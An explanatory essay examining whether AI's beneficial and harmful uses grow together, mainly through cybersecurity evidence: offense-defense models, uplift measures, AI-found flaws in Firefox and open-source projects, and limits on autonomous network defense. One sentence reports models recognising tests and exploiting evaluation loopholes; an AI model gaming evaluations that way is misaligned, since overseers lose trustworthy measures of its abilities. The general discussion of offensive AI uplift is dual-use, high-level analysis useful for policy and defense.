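# Do the beneficial and harmful uses of AI grow together? Evidence from cybersecurity, biology, fraud and persuasion

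## What it means to say that good and harmful uses grow together

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning that people can use the same system for beneficial or harmful ends. Software security is the clearest example. Large programs contain flaws, called vulnerabilities, that may let an outsider crash the program, read its data or take control of it. A model that can read code and find these flaws is useful both to a company that wants to repair its program and to a criminal who wants to break in. In biology, vaccine makers and would-be attackers can both use knowledge of pathogens. A model that can write a scam message may also be able to flag one, and a chatbot can argue for true or false beliefs.

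Many people conclude from such pairs that the two kinds of use grow together, with each gain in a model's usefulness bringing an equal gain in its power to do harm. This belief, the symmetry assumption, matters most when a developer decides whether to release a model. If it is true, the developer can't change the ratio of benefit to harm, only how much of both to accept. Otherwise, some customers, release dates and conditions will bring much benefit and little harm, and these are worth looking for.

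### Three claims inside one assumption

The assumption that good and harmful uses grow together combines three claims that need separate evidence. The capability claim is that the same model skill serves both uses. The uplift claim is that both kinds of user gain equally from that skill. The outcome claim is that these gains cancel out, so there is about as much harm as before.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy made a general-purpose Anthropic model much better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them, although the company had not explicitly trained it to break into software. The two abilities had not arrived together, however, so for a time a developer could offer much of the defensive skill with little of the offensive skill. A month earlier, Anthropic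 had described another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and in internal tests that model almost never produced a working attack on its own.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, supports the capability claim and rejects the uplift claim. It lists "equivalence classes", defensive abilities that attackers can also use, such as testing a network for weak points, finding flaws in code, tracing the cause of a crash and generating patches. But an attacker whose AI-written attempt fails can easily try again, whereas a defender who installs a faulty AI-written patch may bring down a working service. Defenders must test each patch, resolve its conflicts with other software and install it everywhere, which takes hospital systems 471 days on average. Guo and colleagues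 concluded that attackers would gain more in the short term, though they noted that large organizations have computing power and expertise that most attackers lack. They made this forecast in April 2025, mainly by reasoning about the two sides' situations, and did not measure how much each side gained from the same model.

Even if both sides gain equally, the level of harm may still change. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws when attacker and defender both invest more. In both models, growth favors the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. For example, a wall along half a border is of limited use because the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. In the software model, extra searching at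 first helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but later few such flaws are left to find.

If AI in effect multiplies everyone's effort, the same model could make a neglected program less safe and a well-tended one safer. This result depends on defenders being able to approach full coverage, and they may not be able to. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) quotes the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to yield "a larger number of more complex products to defend."

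### Uplift, balance, conversion and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses of the term: the research organization RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends that each study begin by explicitly describing the risk it addresses. RAND's broad sense is the right one here because a term that applies only to attackers cannot be used to compare them with defenders.

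The offense-defense balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe express it as a ratio, D/A, where D is what the defender has invested and A is the smallest investment with which an attacker can expect a given degree of success. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker needs $3 million to get through, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio means an easier attack. They stress that the ratio can change as D grows, so doubling both budgets can change how much success the attacker can expect.

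Another measure compares only the effects of each side's next unit of spending. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) defines R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d), where q is the level of insecurity, a is the attacker's investment in AI and d is the defender's. When R is below 1, another unit of defensive AI lowers insecurity by more than another unit of offensive AI raises it. In that paper's model, R rises as the defender invests more, so a defender who starts with the advantage can lose it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders do better at high levels of investment. The two results concern different quantities and do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that theory alone will not settle which side AI favors. Lohn's study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists forty-four ways in which AI may affect the balance and the character of cyber conflict, and finds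 the field too varied for a single answer.

A model's output affects the world only after conversion, the work that turns the output into a real result such as a shipped patch, an approved vaccine or a stolen payment. The 471 days that hospitals take to complete a repair are a conversion delay for defenders. Attackers also have to convert outputs into results. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that the ability to design a new toxin is dangerous only if somebody can also produce and distribute it.

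Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. It differs from uplift in that it belongs to a release and to society as a whole, whereas uplift belongs to a user. A model may help a criminal a great deal compared with a search engine and still add little risk, if an equally good model is already free to download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea for models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall. Their framework has six steps:

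1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Establish how much of that harm exists already.
3. Describe the defenses already in place.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

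Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of a model also hinders good ones, and that a restriction may reduce good use more than bad. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the harm from misuse divided by the benefit from use. The Targetedness Ratio, as used in their equation, compares how much the restriction reduces misuse with how much it reduces use.

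A hypothetical model that produces $100 million of benefit and $20 million of harm a year has a Value Ratio of 0.2. A filter that removes half the harm and 5% of the benefit has a Targetedness Ratio of 10. The product of the two ratios is 2, because the filter prevents $10 million of harm and gives up $5 million of benefit. For a cruder filter that removes half the harm and a quarter of the benefit, the product is 0.4, because it gives up $25 million of benefit to prevent the same $10 million of harm. If good and harmful uses were inseparable, every restriction would cut both by the same percentage and the Targetedness Ratio would always be 1. How far developers can raise it above 1 is therefore a practical measure of how separable the two uses are.

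### Why "equal" depends on the measure

Suppose a new model raises defenders' success rate at some task from 60% to 80%, and attackers' success rate at theirs from 5% to 10%. Which side gained more depends on the measure. Defenders gained more percentage points, but attackers had the larger relative increase, since their rate doubled while defenders' rose by a third.

| Measure of the gain | Defenders (60% to 80%) | Attackers (5% to 10%) | Larger gain |
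|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 5 | Defenders |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.33 | 2 | Attackers |
| Fall in failure rate | 50% | about 5% | Defenders |
| Ratio of the odds of success | 2.67 | 2.11 | Defenders |

Published research uses more than one of these measures, and none of them is wrong. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tabulates earlier human studies. Some of those studies give uplift as a ratio, such as 2.53 or 4.16, and others as a difference between group averages. A ratio of 4.16 could describe a rise from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%, and the two would have very different consequences for public safety.

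The damage per success also matters. If each side makes 100 attempts, the model adds 20 successes for defenders and 5 for attackers. The added harm then equals the added benefit when a successful attack does four times as much damage as a successful defense prevents. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, they gain 50 successes, and the break-even ratio falls from 4 to 0.4.

The rates can also be combined to calculate an outcome. Suppose that before the new model, defenders find and fix 60% of flaws in time and attackers find 5%. Suppose also that the two searches are independent, and that harm occurs only when attackers find a flaw that defenders have left open. Then 5% × 40% = 2% of flaws lead to harm. With the new model, attackers find 10% of flaws and defenders fix 80% in time, so the share that leads to harm is 10% × 20%, which is still 2%. The outcome claim holds exactly, although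 the uplift claim fails on all four measures in the table. Now suppose that defenders find the additional flaws but ship only half of the additional repairs, so that they fix 70% of flaws instead of 80%. Harm rises from 2% to 3% of flaws, and the whole increase comes from the slow conversion of discoveries into repairs.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use the same model and it leads them to the same flaws, defenders will have closed many of the ones that attackers find, and harm will be lower. Guo and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that randomness in AI outputs will lead the two sides to different flaws. Defenders could then outspend attackers and still leave them many flaws to exploit.

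### What a fair test needs

To test the uplift claim, researchers have to put the same model to both uses. A study of one model helping beginners in biology cannot be directly compared with a study of another model helping programmers patch code. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a paired test, using attack-and-defense contests in which AI agents try both to break into systems and to protect them. The result depended heavily on how a successful defense was defined. When a defense counted only if the system also stayed available to its users, the difference between how often defenders succeeded and how often attackers got in was no longer statistically significant. This does not prove the sides equal, since a small sample can hide a real difference, but it weakens the case for confidently saying that either has the advantage.

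A study also needs a realistic comparison group, whose members have the tools people would use without the model. These increasingly include other AI models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that members of a control group may use AI without permission, and that a developer may update the model halfway through the study. Either can obscure the model's effect. The paper also calls for strict statistical standards, with a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* takes nearly the opposite view, that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for such studies and the better goal is to describe in detail how people use the AI. Such description reveals problems a score would miss. For example, volunteers in that study's AI group got lost when the model invented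 details of the laboratory equipment. But description cannot establish that two gains are equal, so the stricter standards seem right for that purpose.

Finally, the test should measure real-world outcomes. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures what a model can do under test conditions, but not the work of turning that capability into benefit or harm. It may not measure capability reliably either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

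Mosk (2026) measures real-world outcomes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk compared them with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. Relative to that group, the US firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. US firms may differ from Chinese and Russian ones in other ways that affect disclosure. The study also does not test the uplift claim, because only the defenders had the model. The number of exploited flaws can therefore stay steady even when access to the tool is very unequal.

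### Who relies on the assumption, and on which part

Advocates of wide access tend to rely on the uplift claim. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* that AI speeds up both attackers, who find and exploit flaws, and defenders, who find and patch them, so each delay in giving banks, hospitals and utilities the best tools leaves them exposed for longer. This conclusion also depends on the institute's claim that attackers will press on and try to obtain advanced AI whether or not American developers slow public access. The argument is much weaker if attackers have no good substitute for the withheld model, because delay then holds back both sides instead of hurting mainly defenders.

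Kapoor and colleagues explicitly rely on something close to the outcome claim. They judged the marginal risk of open models in automated vulnerability detection to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and that the offense-defense balance would "not change dramatically" as models improved. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs new support after the jump in skill that Carlini and colleagues reported two years later.

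Carlini and colleagues accept the capability claim but reject the outcome claim. They expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, tools that feed a program vast numbers of random inputs to make it crash. They think attackers could benefit more in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

*The dual-use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejects the outcome claim, but for a different reason. It describes benefits and harms as two lines that move apart as models improve. AI may make attackers and defenders better by the same factor, the essay argues, but the effects don't cancel. Everything happens faster, and a single compromised account or missed vulnerability can do more damage because attackers can use AI to chain small mistakes together. The stakes of small failures therefore grow along with the benefits. The essay also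 argues that "good AI will defend us" may not answer this worry, since frontier laboratories and large enterprises may get the best defenses while schools, small firms and volunteer software maintainers face the faster attacks without them.

The essay offers no measurements, and its claim about equal factors is only partly right. Multiplying both sides' success by the same factor changes the outcome, but harm can either rise or fall. Both results are possible with the invented flaws if the model doubles each side's success. If defenders go from fixing 30% to 60% while attackers go from finding 5% to 10%, harm rises from 3.5% of flaws to 4%. If defenders go from 45% to 90% and attackers improve as before, harm falls from 2.75% to 1%.

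The point about distribution is stronger. If attackers double their rate, the harm to an organization that fixes 60% of its flaws and never receives the new model doubles from 2% to 4%, whatever happens to the average. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, there are already more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. Some poorly defended organizations have presumably escaped so far because nobody had time to attack them, and they would lose that protection once AI did more of the attackers' work.

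## Finding and fixing software flaws: Firefox and open-source projects

In 2025, AI agents were much better at repairing a known software flaw than at finding an unknown one. Andy Zhang, Joey Ji and colleagues measured both skills with BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real flaws in 25 software systems. Outside researchers had earned between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. On the same code, an agent may have to detect a flaw without a description, exploit a flaw that the researchers describe, or patch that flaw. A patch counts only if it stops the known attack and the program still works.

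With up to three attempts per task, the best agents' scores were 12.5% for detecting flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for patching them. Commercial coding assistants were better at patching flaws than exploiting them. OpenAI's Codex, running the o3 model, patched 90% and exploited 47.5%. The agents that Zhang and colleagues built had more similar scores on the two tasks. These results are weak evidence against the uplift claim, because nobody measured how well people would have done without the agents, and a flaw may be easier to patch than to exploit once someone has described it.

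Finding flaws has since become much easier. On another benchmark, CyberGym, models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The two benchmarks set different tasks, so their scores do not form a single trend. But maintainers, the programmers who look after a piece of software, also say that the AI reports they get used to be mostly worthless and are now good. The remaining part of conversion is approving and releasing patches, which BountyBench did not score.

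Two groups of defenders with very different resources received findings from the same model, Claude Mythos Preview. One was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the other was several hundred open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla pays engineers to maintain it, while many of the other projects depend on volunteers.

### Firefox: from candidate to shipped fix

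Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In all, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Mythos Preview accounts for roughly 300 of the 423 flaws fixed in April. This figure combines 271 flaws credited to the model with about a third of another 111 that Mozilla found itself. Mozilla attributes the rest of the 111 about equally to other models and to older methods such as fuzzing. Outsiders reported the remaining 41. Without Mythos Preview's share, April would still have had about 115 fixes, roughly four to six times the usual monthly number. Monthly fixes had already reached 60 to 70 in February and March. Mozilla credits both better models and its own better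 ways of directing them for the increase.

A candidate flaw becomes a shipped fix in six steps:

1. Mozilla picks a part of the code to examine, using engineers' judgment and automated signals.
2. The model looks for a flaw there, then writes and runs a test that should trigger it. Candidates that it cannot reproduce go no further.
3. Mozilla removes duplicates of bugs it already knows about.
4. Engineers decide how severe the bug is and how urgently it needs a fix.
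5. Engineers write a patch, review it and test it.
6. Release managers put the patch into a new version of Firefox.

Running a test in step 2 made the searches practical. Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge code by reading it, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. The later steps still take a lot of human work. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes working long days for several months. Other projects may be able to reuse the search software, but each has to build the rest of the process around its own code, tools and procedures.

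A high-severity bug is not yet a working attack. Mozilla uses that rating when ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug and cause a kind of crash that attackers can sometimes exploit. It generally does not build an attack to check whether the bug is exploitable. Firefox also runs the code that handles each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over one sandbox usually needs more flaws to get out of it and past the operating system's own protections. Several of the bugs that Mozilla published are useful only to someone who has already taken over a sandbox. In Mozilla's logs, the models also repeatedly tried and failed to escape by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

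These layers give defenders an advantage in conversion. Defenders can fix a bug as soon as they know it is real, without working out whether anyone could use it, while an attacker needs a complete chain of flaws through the layers. Suppose an attack requires one flaw in each of two layers, and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of having each. The chance of having both is 25%. Fixes that halve the chance for each layer cut this to about 6%.

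The layers also make the benefit hard to measure. The 180 high-severity fixes do not equal 180 prevented attacks, and Mozilla does not estimate how many complete chains they broke. It also does not say how many candidates its engineers rejected or have yet to fix, so the 271 fixes do not give a success rate to compare with other projects.

### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, which it reported to the maintainers. It publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). In May, Coopersmith (2026) sent the early figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the later totals.

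| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. That rate is weak evidence about the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most severe. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, and some of those may be false alarms.

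The number of patches does not show whether users have installed them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic thought in May that its count was probably too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The company also conceded that Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded system.

Nearly 3,500 of the 5,087 reports also came after May 22, and maintainers have usually had 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public. The low share of patches in November therefore partly reflects how recent many reports were. But lack of time does not explain all of it. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have repaired only 39% of those early flaws after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and does not see every repair.

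Searching takes much less time. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes full scans of 230 code repositories in three days in August, using a later model, Claude Mythos 5. The volunteers who deal with the results also get reports from other people using AI models. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that the CVE program, which assigns identifying numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities, had listed 88,601 for the year by October 29, up 125.3% on the same date in 2025. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Under its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic now tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

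### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

A week after the November update, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates to get a fix rate of about 0.6%, and calls the result "a staggering failure." The dashboard's own figures give a rate of 12%.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of numbers and found that both came from Anthropic. Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not changed the details. VulnCheck counted the 217 entries whose status is "fixed." The dashboard's 629 includes those 217 and other flaws for which maintainers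 have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 figure is the better count of repaired flaws, and it is fairest to compare it with the 5,087 reports, since maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

VulnCheck also noted that ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. It took this to confirm its earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings are the same bug. When Anthropic removed these repeats and some withdrawn findings in November, its totals for reported and acknowledged flaws fell. The rise in duplicates is a good reason to distrust the earlier totals, but it does not show that outsiders found and fixed the flaws first.

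The critique's argument about pace is better supported. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates, while the number of ledger entries marked "fixed" rose by 15. The severity ratings are another weak point. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of those flaws. It concludes that the findings are not very useful to attackers. That may be right, but the low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which is the purpose of the program. CVE counts are also a poor measure of how many flaws were found, since Mozilla grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers.

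Both companies have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that its article ends by advertising its products. Anthropic sells the models that found the flaws. Cornelißen himself runs a small AI scanning project.

### OSS Scanner and curl

The outside firms could not keep up with the candidates, so Anthropic began to offer maintainers reports that nobody had reviewed. Its OSS Scanner service, launched on October 8, 2026, scans open-source projects for free if they sign up, and emails them the findings. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of an early version, in which professional testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting a flaw, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was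 wrong. A member of the OpenSSL project, which makes widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

The results were less encouraging for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had been skeptical since May. SecurityWeek reported that a first Mythos scan listed five "confirmed" flaws, that hours of checking reduced these to one of low severity, and that Stenberg dismissed the excitement about the model as "primarily marketing."

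In September, however, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The curl team confirmed it within hours, brought its next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on October 14, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Stenberg still thought an attacker would have had only a slim chance of exploiting the flaw.

After curl signed up for the service, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts:

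| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

The figures of 5 out of 45 and 85 out of 97 are not directly comparable, because the earlier test was limited to findings that looked severe, while Anthropic had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low severity. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem. The model was usually right that something was wrong but much less reliable about whether it mattered to users. Stenberg may take curl out of the program if later batches are equally trivial.

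Accurate reports can create more work for maintainers than bad ones, which they can discard. Stenberg writes that worthless AI reports have almost disappeared since the spring and that the harder problem now is "high volume, high quality." Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but most fixes still took human work, and 11 of the 41 real problems remained open when he wrote.

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so its members could recover. Because the project is short of labor, since October 26 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg acknowledges that disclosing these flaws earlier gives attackers slightly more time to use them before a fix comes out.

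### GitHub's pilot of checked reports

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried sending maintainers fewer reports and doing more work on each one. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. A Microsoft model first searched for flaws, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out how to fix it. The manual checks took about two days per project.

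By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and shipped 14 of the fixes in official releases, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. A maintainer of one of the six projects, the image-processing program ImageMagick, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, maintainers would need about 2,500 to 5,100 hours to read and understand Anthropic's 5,087 reports.

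The pilot's 56% and Anthropic's 12% may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's dashboard describes a patched flaw as one for which maintainers have released a fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed," which can happen well before a release. If the dashboard's description is right, the comparable figure for GitHub's pilot is 14%. The pilot's six projects had also all received money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have been unusually well prepared.

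Even so, the pilot's result is plausible, because it moved work from overstretched maintainers to paid staff. Cornelißen's project also checks every finding before reporting it, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But this approach takes a lot of labor. At two days per project, a team like Microsoft's would need 1,360 working days, more than five years, to cover the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard.

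### Why equal growth can help attackers first and defenders later

Offensive-then-defensive scaling, as Garfinkel and Dafoe call it, helps explain why slow repair matters so much. When attackers and defenders increase their searching for flaws equally, attackers benefit first and defenders later. This happens because the two sides rarely find the same flaw when both search very little, but often do when both search a lot.

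In a toy model, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share p of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers find 100p flaws, and a share 1 − p of those is still open, so they can use 100p(1 − p). Attackers can use 9 flaws when each side finds 10%, 25 when each finds 50%, and 9 again when each finds 90%. Both sides have equally good tools throughout, so the uplift claim is true by construction, but the outcome claim is false for most changes in p because the number of usable flaws rises and then falls.

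If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, the number that attackers can use becomes 100p(1 − fp). The table compares complete repair with two of the observed repair rates, 56% from GitHub's pilot and 12% from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All found flaws fixed | 56% fixed | 12% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 36 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 | 80 |

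If defenders fix 12% of the flaws they find, every improvement in search tools helps attackers. The number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2f), and p cannot exceed 1, so the number starts to fall only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. Otherwise, the defensive phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern never begins, however good the search becomes.

The 12% figure is an imprecise measure of how many flaws get repaired. It will rise as maintainers work through recent reports, though the share they fix before an attacker finds the same flaw matters more. But the figure covers only reported flaws. Anthropic has confirmed others that it has not yet had the capacity to report, and including them would lower the rate.

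### Can defenders win?

Mozilla has concluded from its work on Firefox that defenders can win. This requires the supply of flaws to run out, or at least that defenders fix flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Some evidence suggests that the supply can shrink. Several of the bugs that Mozilla fixed had been in the code for 15 or 20 years, and each is gone for good once users have the new version. But Mozilla also says that it has not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. According to Stenberg, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, after almost thirty years of work on a much smaller program.

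Programmers also keep adding flaws, and AI helps them write more code. In the toy version, when each side finds 90% of the flaws and defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use about 2 of every 20 new flaws. If defenders fix only 12% of what they find, attackers can use about 16. A defender who repairs quickly can tolerate a steady supply of new flaws, though some will always be open. Mozilla plans to have its models check each change as programmers make it, which would catch some of these flaws before release.

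The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is also doubtful. Stenberg thinks other people with AI tools would probably have found and reported the same problems if curl had not asked for Anthropic's scan. In June, VulnCheck estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog and expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws in the meantime. Such overlap helps defenders if they fix the flaws they find. If both sides found the same 50 of the 100 flaws and defenders fixed those 50, attackers could use none, compared with 25 if the searches were independent. If each side found the 50 that the other missed, attackers could use all 50 that they found.

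Finding the same flaws as attackers does little for defenders who are slow to fix them. If both sides find the same 90 flaws and defenders fix 12% of them, attackers can still use about 79, almost as many as the 80 they could use if the two sides searched independently. Published fixes can also help people find more flaws. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes or for gaps in the repair. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who have not yet updated.

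In the toy version, both sides also get the same tool at the same time, but Mozilla had Mythos Preview while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. Firefox is a favorable case because Mozilla had that head start, has a large paid staff and controls its own releases. Those advantages make Mozilla's claim credible for Firefox, although its figures are for bugs fixed, not attacks prevented.

The case is much less convincing for volunteer projects with a growing backlog, and free scans alone will not close the gap. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A project that is already behind would mostly get a longer list of flaws to fix.

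## Attacking and defending live computer networks

A patch protects a company only after somebody installs it, and on a live network that means changing systems that staff and customers are using. Companies also have to spot intruders, lock stolen accounts and decide what to disconnect during an attack. AI agents can help with all of this, but they can also help intruders. How much each side gains depends partly on how freely it can let an agent act.

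Defenders have much less freedom than attackers, according to *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, begins the post with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face only technical problems while defenders face only political ones.

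### Chismon's case that AI favors attackers

Chismon's argument, as Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports it, has five steps:

1. An attack gives a clear sign of success, such as malicious software contacting its owner. Automated tools work well when they can tell whether they have succeeded.
2. Defensive work often gives no such sign, so an agent may not know whether its action made the network safer.
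3. An attack that goes wrong may simply fail. A defensive action that goes wrong can take down the system it was meant to protect, for example when a patch disables remote access or a firewall rule blocks a business function.
4. Because mistakes are so costly and success is so hard to measure, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.
5. Defenders therefore cannot use AI in the way attackers can, and AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defense struggles to keep up.

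Clear signs of success also help developers train models. Withers (2025) notes in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the think tank CNAS, that finding and exploiting flaws are good training tasks because computers can often check the results automatically. Some defensive tasks, such as patching in BountyBench, can be checked automatically too. The defense of a whole network is much harder to score, because a month with no reported breach may mean that the defenses held, that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed the breach.

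Even if both sides had perfect feedback, mistakes would still hurt defenders more than attackers. Suppose a defender's agent takes 1,000 actions a month and gets 99% of them right. The ten mistakes could cause ten outages. An attacker whose agent fails in 99% of 1,000 attempts still gets into ten networks. Failed attempts can also hurt attackers by alerting the victim or leaving evidence for the police. Spies who need to stay hidden have more to lose than a criminal gang that can move on to another target.

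The same reasoning applies to deciding when a defender can skip human approval. Let p be the chance that an automatic action is right, B the loss it prevents if it is right, and C the damage it does if it is wrong. On average, the action is worth taking when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If wrongly shutting down a factory's network does nine times as much damage as a correct shutdown prevents, the agent has to be right more than 90% of the time. If staff can undo a mistaken block within a minute, so that C is a tenth of B, being right 10% of the time is enough.

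Chismon's own advice fits this calculation. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk uses such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. His conclusion is therefore convincing for drastic actions on important systems, but much weaker for small, reversible ones. Requiring a person to approve every action would deny defenders benefits they can safely have.

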